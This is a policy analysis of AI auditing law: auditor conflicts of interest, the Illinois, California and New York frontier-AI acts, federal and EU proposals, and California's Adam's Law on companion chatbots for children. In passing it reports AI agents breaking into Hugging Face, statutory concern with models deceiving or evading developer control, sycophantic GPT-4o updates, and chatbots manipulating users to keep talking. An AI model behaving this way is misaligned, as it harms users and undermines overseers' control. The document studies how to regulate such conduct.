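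Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who worked in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Lawyers may advise this because a published audit can become evidence in a discrimination suit. The published ratios may therefore be better than those of the tools in use overall, even if every auditor did honest work.

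Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits by 11 auditors for *Auditing the Audits*. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did publish some unwelcome numbers. But the data were often poor. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for more than half of them. One audit used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants, so it could not show how the tool treats real ones.

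One auditor awarded passes against various standards, and the researchers found no published report in which it had failed anyone. They also found 13 reports with versions for both 2023 and 2024, and almost all had the same auditor in both years. Employers may have kept the same auditor because it was lenient, or because it did good work or already knew their data.

City officials should have caught some of the weak audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged their enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. In the staff's test of the city's hotline, 75% of calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency had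 also not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

New York's record doesn't show that employers' payments weakened the audits, because there was no comparison group of employers with assigned auditors. Paying auditors from pooled fees would not have supplied the missing data or stopped employers from deciding that the law didn't cover them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

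### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act has stronger audit rules. Each year, an outside auditor must assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether very large platforms such as YouTube and TikTok comply, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). The audit report goes to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that if the report is not positive, the platform must take the steps needed to implement the auditor's recommendations. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, though the act forbids fees that depend on the result.

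*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. It focused on rules about recommendation systems, advertising to children and the use of sensitive data in advertising. Different auditors approached the same requirements inconsistently, and their work often lacked technical depth.

The auditors followed a standard rooted in financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed managers, watched procedures being carried out and sometimes repeated the procedures themselves. This works reasonably well for a payment system, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommendation system behaves differently for each user and keeps changing.

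Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research that shows what such an audit can miss. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to accounts that had never left a comment. An auditor who checked only that an explanation appeared would have found nothing wrong. Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms with simulated users, much as an AI auditor would test a chatbot.

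They also warn that auditors who depend financially on platforms could produce biased results. But the flaws they document are in the auditors' methods, and an auditor with no financial ties using the same checklist would also have missed the false explanation.

### Comparing the remedies

Some auditors will report honestly no matter who pays them. But outsiders can't easily tell which ones, so lawmakers usually try to change the auditors' incentives or have someone check their work.

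| Remedy | What it fixes | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a public body | The company can't shop for a lenient auditor | The body may choose badly or have favourites, and needs enough qualified auditors to choose from |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's pay doesn't depend on pleasing one company | Someone has to set the fee, and a low one buys a superficial audit |
| Rotation | A comfortable relationship has to end | Each new auditor must learn the company afresh, and leniency can still attract the next client |
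| Cooling-off periods | Auditors have less reason to please a future employer | Fewer specialists are available in a small field |
| Bans on side business | Consulting income can't outweigh the audit fee | The audit fee still creates a conflict |
| Repeat checks | False or careless findings may come to light | Some tests are done twice, and matters of judgement are hard to recheck |
| Auditor liability | Negligent auditors pay for the harm they contribute to | Auditors may write vague conclusions, and small nonprofits may struggle to afford insurance |
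| An inspector of auditors | Someone can compare many audits and bar bad auditors | The inspector may be weak, underfunded or close to the industry |

Auditor rotation looks weak by itself. Auditors in Gujarat reported false readings even though the state already limited them to three years in a row at the same plant. Cooling-off periods deal with a narrower problem and are easier to write into law. A 2025 version of a California bill to create a registry of AI auditors would have required a 12-month gap between auditing a company and working for it, in either order, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

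Several remedies work better together. In the earlier example, a favourable report saves the audit firm an expected $500,000. If an inspector rechecks one audit in five and always notices a dishonest one, the penalty must exceed $2.5 million to make dishonesty unprofitable. If the firm also sells consulting to the client, the penalty must exceed $10 million, which could bankrupt a small firm. Banning consulting and assigning auditors would leave the firm with much less to gain from pleasing the company, so the loss of future assignments might be enough to deter it. Rechecks would still matter, because a company could secretly pay its assigned auditor, as Duflo and colleagues point out. And if companies chose their own auditors, lenient ones could still attract clients despite the rechecks.

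A pool need not cost large developers much. A levy of 0.01% on OpenAI's projected revenue for 2026 would raise $3.5 million, enough for a moderate-assurance audit at about $1 million and some repeat checks. An operator with $500,000 in revenue would pay $50, far less than its own audit would cost. Large companies would therefore subsidise audits of small ones, and might object to doing so.

Insurers could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have a strong financial reason to want an accurate estimate of risk. Insurer-funded audits would help most with harms that lead to large claims, such as a death or a major security breach. An insurer has less reason to investigate whether a chatbot makes millions of people slightly lonelier, because few of them will sue. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model, because there is so little evidence about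 the alternatives. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial ties and standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

They also propose a body to inspect AI auditors, modelled on the accounting oversight board, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. New York's experience suggests that such a body would need technical staff and someone to check its work. The city agency took no money from the employers it oversaw, yet it missed most of the problems the Comptroller found.

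Auditor liability needs more care in AI than in accounting, where the standards are much older. An auditor who ignored failed tests should be held responsible, but one who followed the best available method and missed an unknown danger perhaps should not be. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability.

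Because there are so few specialists, a public body could start by assigning auditors for narrow tests, such as checking whether crisis referrals appear. Many competent firms could learn to run these tests, and others could repeat them. Deeper audits of training and launch decisions would need longer assignments and an inspector who could read the auditor's working papers. For both kinds of audit, the law would have to require developers to accept the assigned auditor. If a developer could refuse, it would still be choosing its own auditor, even if a public pool paid the fee.

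## Which laws now require AI developers to be audited?

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York regulate the same developers but rely instead on published documents and incident reports. California has also begun to regulate auditors, and some proposals there and in Congress would go further than Illinois's law.

### Whom the Illinois law covers

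Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its audit requirement applies to a *large frontier developer*, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An operator that only builds a companion chatbot on another company's model is not covered, however many people use the chatbot.

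A covered developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

All of this concerns *catastrophic risk*, which the act defines narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to do one of three things:

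- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

### What the auditor does

Each year the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the act that covers the framework and the published risk summaries. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend any applicable improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

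The auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer met the Illinois act's deadlines for reporting incidents, because those are in a different part of the act. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the act defines such incidents narrowly. Because nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the act would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the agents had used deception against OpenAI's own controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

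The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The act doesn't specifically mention access to models or interviews with staff, so an auditor who wants either would have to argue that the audit requires it.

Under the Illinois act, developers still pay their own auditors, with some limits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether profitable consulting work would count. The act also doesn't require developers to change auditors or let the state assign one, so a developer could still look for a lenient auditor.

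The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive only the redacted report, even if they request access. The Illinois act does not give auditors the right to say publicly whether they consider the redactions justified, although METR can do so for Anthropic's redactions.

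### Penalties and weak promises

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the published framework. The maximum first fine is roughly 15 minutes of OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue. It is also about the price of a moderate-assurance audit, so a developer might save nothing by complying the first time. Bad publicity and the larger fines for repeat violations would probably deter developers more than the first fine.

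Injured users can't sue under the act, but they may still benefit from it. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit findings could become evidence in other lawsuits and show regulators a company's weaknesses. It advises developers to consider how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, would apply to an audit.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model until its filters block 99% of test requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor then finds in the launch records that the developer released a model whose filters blocked only 97%. The auditor would have to describe this deviation in its report, and the attorney general could sue over it.

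But if the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the same 97% might have counted as full compliance. Developers choose their own thresholds, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. This could encourage developers to weaken their frameworks, although they must publish and justify any material change, and readers can compare frameworks across developers.

The developer's chatbot might also fail to refer users to a crisis line in 4% of the conversations where it should. The auditor would have no duty to mention this, even if hundreds of people died over a year, because each death would be a separate incident and none would involve the three kinds of conduct in the definition. Flattery and emotional dependence are outside the audit for the same reason. A developer could promise more in its framework than the law requires, but it could then be fined for breaking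 the extra promise.

Illinois legislators also considered a separate, broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. As introduced, it would have required large chatbot providers to publish and follow child protection plans, but its synopsis mentioned outside audits only for large frontier developers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act share most of the Illinois system apart from the audit.

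| | Illinois | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's yearly revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million |
| People killed or seriously injured in a catastrophe | More than 50 | More than 50 | 100 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
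| Yearly independent audit | From 2028 | None | None |

Levi and colleagues set out these thresholds and deadlines. All three states leave enforcement to the attorney general, and injured people cannot sue under these laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

California and New York officials who doubt a developer's account can compare it with incident reports and sue over false statements, but they have no auditor's report to consult. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill became law. They also removed audits from a bill on bias in health care AI.

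In a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the market for AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. These groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but researchers who favour auditing also report a shortage of specialists.

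One way to respond to this shortage is to require audits by a set date, as Illinois did, leaving auditors a year and a half to prepare. The requirement guarantees customers, which gives firms a reason to hire and train specialists. But if too few are ready by 2028, developers may get superficial audits like those New York City's employers did. Another way is to set criteria for auditors first, as California did. That may eventually produce better audits, but auditors have little reason to meet demanding criteria if nobody has to hire them.

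### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

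The agency must also set procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. Grounds to consider include false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

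Registered auditors must follow several rules on conflicts of interest:

- They can't audit a company if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count by itself.
- They can't audit a system that they helped to design or run.
- They can't assign someone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the past 12 months.
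- Individual auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on its audit.

The final law dropped a requirement that auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited, so an auditor can apply for a job there the day after the audit ends.

AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe the limits of the work, including gaps in access. This would make it harder to present a cursory audit as a thorough one, although the bill requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, not to the public. Auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years, which would let an investigator check old audits.

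Auditors can easily join the registry by submitting their contact details, credentials and procedures, along with a description of up to 500 words. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. It can investigate complaints and remove an auditor who breaks the rules, but the law doesn't require it to repeat a sample of audits, the way engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their own profession's standards, and California's accountancy board would investigate complaints against them. The board has experience disciplining auditors, which the new agency lacks. But some of the first audits of European platforms were weak, partly because auditors applied financial auditing methods to recommendation systems. An accounting firm would need staff who can test a model as well as inspect paperwork.

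Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires AI developers to be audited. This is explicit in SB 813, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes its framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 regulates only auditors, who carry out audits that other laws require or that companies choose to buy. SB 1119, for example, requires child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

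Illinois requires audits of frontier developers but has no registry or inspector for the auditors, while California is building oversight of auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois developers might choose a firm that California has recognised, since Illinois law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, but they don't have to.

### From private regulators to voluntary auditors

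SB 813 began as a plan for private regulation. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, had proposed in 2019 that governments license private companies to regulate AI and let them compete for business. The government would set goals, such as an acceptable level of risk, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve them.

The first version of SB 813 resembled this idea. California's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have submitted its own plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and models escaping control. It could have certified AI models and applications that met its requirements, and revoked the certification of those that didn't.

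A private regulator can pay for scarce experts and revise its methods faster than a legislature can. Several regulators trying different tests might also discover better ones. But a developer that can choose its regulator has a reason to prefer a lenient one, just as a factory does when choosing its auditor, and the attorney general would have had to notice the leniency and end that regulator's designation.

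The bill would also have protected developers in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, though the person suing could still have won by proving otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek voluntary certification, but a mistaken certificate could have made it harder for people who were harmed to win compensation.

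Legislators first dropped the presumption and replaced the private regulators with a state commission that would designate IVOs. By June 2026 the commission was to have seven members and publish two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The final law has no commission. Under it, the Government Operations Agency is to consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

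A small part of the legal benefit remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use it as evidence of care, and the jury would decide how much it proved. Without the presumption, an injured person faces a lower legal hurdle, and developers gain less from a voluntary audit.

### The Assure Act

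On December 7, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, introduced a California bill that would go much further. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists the Secure AI Project and Encode AI as the bill's co-sponsors.

California's proposed Assure Act would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). State officials could halt the training of a model in an emergency, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers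 introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

An auditor who works at the company all year could notice problems during training that a yearly audit might find months later or miss. METR and the other groups now inside Anthropic and OpenAI have some of this access, but only on terms the companies accepted, whereas a law could give auditors a right to it.

Auditors who share an office with a developer's staff for years may also come to think like them, and it would still matter who selects and pays the auditors. The power to halt training would matter more than any fine in the Illinois act, because stopping a run can put a developer behind its competitors. It would also make officials' mistakes more harmful, though a clear definition of an emergency and a quick appeal would reduce that risk.

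### Federal proposals

Federal proposals differ on who may evaluate a model and who may stop it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the director of a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license and oversee auditors, which the draft calls IVOs, the same term California uses.

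Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The IVO would check compliance and judge whether the developer's framework was adequate. This would fix a weakness of the Illinois law, because an auditor could criticise a promise for being too vague. Developers would have to provide access to staff and unredacted documents. The center would receive the audit results, refer problems to the US attorney general or other agencies, and suspend or revoke the licences of IVOs that broke the rules.

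Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits of AI models, and OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Without such records, an auditor who arrives a year later has to rely on what staff remember.

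The framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). The government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. As described there, the framework doesn't set a percentage, but even 1% of OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue would be $350 million. Anthropic also suggested exploring licences for evaluators and paying them from government or pooled funds.

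In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| Proposal | Who could evaluate models | How officials could act on a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | IVOs with a federal licence | The center could refer matters to the attorney general or other agencies |
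| Anthropic's June framework | Qualified independent evaluators, possibly with a licence | The government could block or delay release |
| Anthropic's October bill | Evaluators without a licence | The government could block a model after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

If auditors need a licence, the government can revoke it when they are careless. But licensing can also keep out small nonprofits that can't afford a long application, and several of the most experienced evaluators are small nonprofits. Until there are more auditors, the government could grant provisional licences and review the auditors' early work.

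The court requirement is a bigger difference. It would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. Anthropic may have had this in mind after the Department of Commerce made it suspend foreign users' access to two models in June. But a serious risk may not be imminent. If an auditor found that a model gave dangerous help with biological weapons but no one was known to be planning an attack, the government might struggle to prove before release that the risk was imminent. Officials could instead block the model first and have a court review the decision quickly afterward.

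### Rules outside the United States

Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment and after significant changes, according to Cooley. The European Union's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check that they comply with the Act.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. The AI Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then reduce the risks, report serious incidents and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The act doesn't require an outsider to carry out these evaluations.

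The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but it could also benefit a developer that didn't search hard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the act.

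An outside evaluation under the code tests a model's risks, whereas the Illinois audit examines whether a company followed its framework, so a developer could pass the audit even if its model did badly in the evaluation. The code also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. This is closer to what happens in everyday conversations than anything in the Illinois definition, but it refers to manipulation on a large scale, so developers can assess it without checking whether a chatbot flatters its users.

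The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times the maximum first fine in Illinois. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who would not depend on the developer for the job.

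## Which laws limit chatbot designs that keep people talking?

The frontier laws in Illinois, California and New York would not stop a company from designing a chatbot that urges a lonely teenager to keep talking. Some states address this in separate laws on companion chatbots, but the strictest rules in those laws protect only children. The most detailed of these laws is California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and most of its rules take effect on July 1, 2027.

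### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's SB 243 of 2025 set basic rules for companion chatbots. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is artificial. The operator must also publish and follow a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Users the operator knows are minors get extra protection, such as a break reminder every three hours. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online.

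SB 243 doesn't limit how long anyone talks to a chatbot or how much it flatters them, and a child can ignore the required reminder. The law also doesn't require any outside check. According to TechNet, a technology trade group quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed the audit clause because companies had shown them how burdensome audits would be and how much confidential information they might expose. TechNet also argued that audits don't necessarily make products safer than thorough internal testing does.

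The same year, legislators passed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom vetoed it because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of these products. The objection was reasonable, since almost any language model can produce a harmful answer if a user tries hard enough. But he promised to work on a replacement. Legislators later wrote Adam's Law, building on a ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had proposed and then put on hold. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

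Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors and replaces them with its own. The deletion has no specified start date, so it should take effect on California's usual date, January 1, 2027. The replacements start six months later. Unless legislators fix this, operators will apparently have no state duty in the first half of 2027 to remind children to take breaks.

### Which products and users it covers

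Adam's Law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what a product can do, not how a company markets it. The committee's analysis treats ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots because they can remember past chats, use emotional language and flatter users. The definition leaves out customer service bots, video game characters and simple voice assistants.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Another California law helps operators determine age. From 2027, parents can set up a child's phone or computer to send apps an age bracket, such as "under 13", without identifying the child. An age bracket reveals less than a copy of a passport, but this method can fail if the child borrows a parent's laptop.

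An operator can also bar children from its product. It must then determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it is exempt from the risk assessment, the design rules and the audits. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025, so if it keeps the ban, Adam's Law will mostly require it to run an age check. This protects children well if the check works, but a 15-year-old who gets past it will be using a product with no time limit and no rule against flattery.

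### Risk assessments before release

Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator that lets children use it must assess the risks to them and take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users would probably have counted as substantial, though OpenAI would have made that judgement first.

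Adam's Law lists four kinds of harm to assess:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- illegal discrimination

Most effects that researchers have measured so far, such as a small rise in loneliness, would not be severe enough to count. A company might also argue that a reasonable child would not have reacted as badly as one who was already depressed. Business groups object that children differ so much in maturity and resilience that companies can't tell what the psychological standard means.

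The assessment must summarise the results of the operator's evaluations and describe its methods. An operator that used only public benchmarks, which are standard tests open to everyone, must justify running no others. This requirement is useful because a company can train its model to do well on a test it already knows. The operator does not have to publish the assessment, and parents see only a "child safety policy" that describes the protections in general terms.

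### Time limits, memory and notifications

By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits. The daily limit covers all of one operator's companion chatbots together, so a child can't get more time by switching to a different character in the same app. But a child can still spend two hours a day with each operator's chatbots. The law also doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session begins, so the daily limit matters more than the session limit.

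TechNet complained that these limits would apply equally to a romantic companion and to a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. A student with a deadline could reach the limit before finishing. Parents can extend the limit, but some teenagers have no parent who will set up an account. A limit that counted only personal conversations would avoid this problem, though the operator would have to classify what children talk about.

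The law requires push notifications, which apps send to bring users back, to be off by default. The same applies to "persistent conversational memory", the use of earlier conversations in later ones. Memory can make a chatbot feel like a friend, and it made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases. Operators may turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls against the gradual weakening of the chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken this way in long conversations. Operators may use information from earlier chats with a child of any age when the child's safety requires it.

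### Fourteen kinds of barred behaviour

Adam's Law names 14 kinds of behaviour that an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent when a chatbot talks to a child. Some concern dangerous content, such as encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. Others deal with how a chatbot builds and exploits a relationship. The operator must try to stop it from:

- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
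- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context
- asking for gifts or purchases that it presents as necessary to keep the relationship going

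These rules would cover most of the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. A chatbot that told a 14-year-old "You're leaving already?" would be discouraging a break. The most effective tactic in their experiment, hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to tell the user, is a harder case because it doesn't ask anyone to stay. If a prosecutor claimed that the hint discouraged a break, the operator could defend it as ordinary conversation.

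The rule on emotional support will also require judgement. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot at two in the morning that her friends have dropped her. The chatbot probably complies if it comforts her and suggests talking to her sister the next day, but probably not if it tells her that she can always count on it when people let her down. An operator worried about lawsuits may make the chatbot avoid the subject, in which case she would get neither reply.

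Operators only have to take reasonable measures, so one bad reply doesn't prove a violation. This protects a company that tested its chatbot carefully and still missed something. It also means a parent or prosecutor needs to know both what the chatbot told the child and what the company did before release.

If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked, provided this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. After notifying a parent, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, the operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years. This gives families who later sue a better chance of finding out what the chatbot told their child.

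### Advertising and purchases

Operators may not target advertisements at a child using personal information from the conversation or tracking across other companies' websites and apps. They may show labelled, age-appropriate advertisements based on the child's age, rough location and device, and on any interest in goods or services the child mentions during the session. A boy who asks about football boots could see an advertisement for them, but the operator couldn't add his interest in football to a lasting profile.

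So a company can still earn money from a child's attention within the time limits. OpenAI's own promise not to show advertisements to users it believes are under 18 is stricter. An earlier draft of the rules would have required measures to keep product advertising out of children's chats.

The law also forbids selling children's personal information. Operators can use what they collect through the chatbot only for specified purposes, such as safety or providing the service the child asked for. This may restrict training on children's conversations and ratings. But an operator could argue that such training is necessary to "maintain" the service, and the law's text doesn't settle the question.

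### Who can sue

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million, which is 50 times the maximum fine for a first violation of Illinois's law on catastrophic risks.

Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, can also sue over failures in crisis support, default settings, notices to children or measures against prohibited behaviour. They cannot sue over a missing audit or an illegal advertisement. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must be serious emotional distress. A family that wins recovers its actual losses and legal fees. Under SB 243, people could recover at least $1,000 per violation, which gave them a reason to sue over smaller injuries.

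California treated social media differently in a law Newsom signed the same day. A large platform that carelessly injures a child can owe $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages, whichever is greater, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). A family harmed by a chatbot gets no such minimum, even though its losses may be just as hard to quantify.

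### Audits from 2029

Adam's Law requires an operator to have an independent child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first offers a companion chatbot to the public, whichever is later. The operator must have another audit every two years, and also before releasing a substantial modification that its own risk assessment has found to increase the risk to children. These rules come from the shorter of two versions of the law's audit section, which applies because AB 1405, the law on AI auditors, has also been enacted.

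Operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032. This spares start-ups a large cost, since a moderate-assurance audit at about $1 million would take a tenth of the revenue of a company earning $10 million. But many specialised companion apps, including some designed to build emotional attachment, are probably below the threshold. The design rules will bind them from July 2027, so they could operate for four and a half years before any auditor has to check their compliance.

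The auditor examines whether the operator has policies and practices for complying with the law and has followed them. The auditor must describe the operator's measures to protect children, the tests of whether those measures work, and any material deviation from the law. The operator must provide all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but can forbid the auditor to take notes or make copies. The law does not explicitly require the auditor to test the chatbot, so an auditor could review the operator's own test results without ever sending the chatbot a message. That would repeat the mistake of the European auditors who relied on documents and interviews.

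The operator sends the attorney general a summary of the report within 30 business days and publishes a shorter summary within 90 days. The attorney general needs a reason to request the full report, which stays confidential. If an operator plays down a serious failure in its summary, officials may not realise they have a reason to request it.

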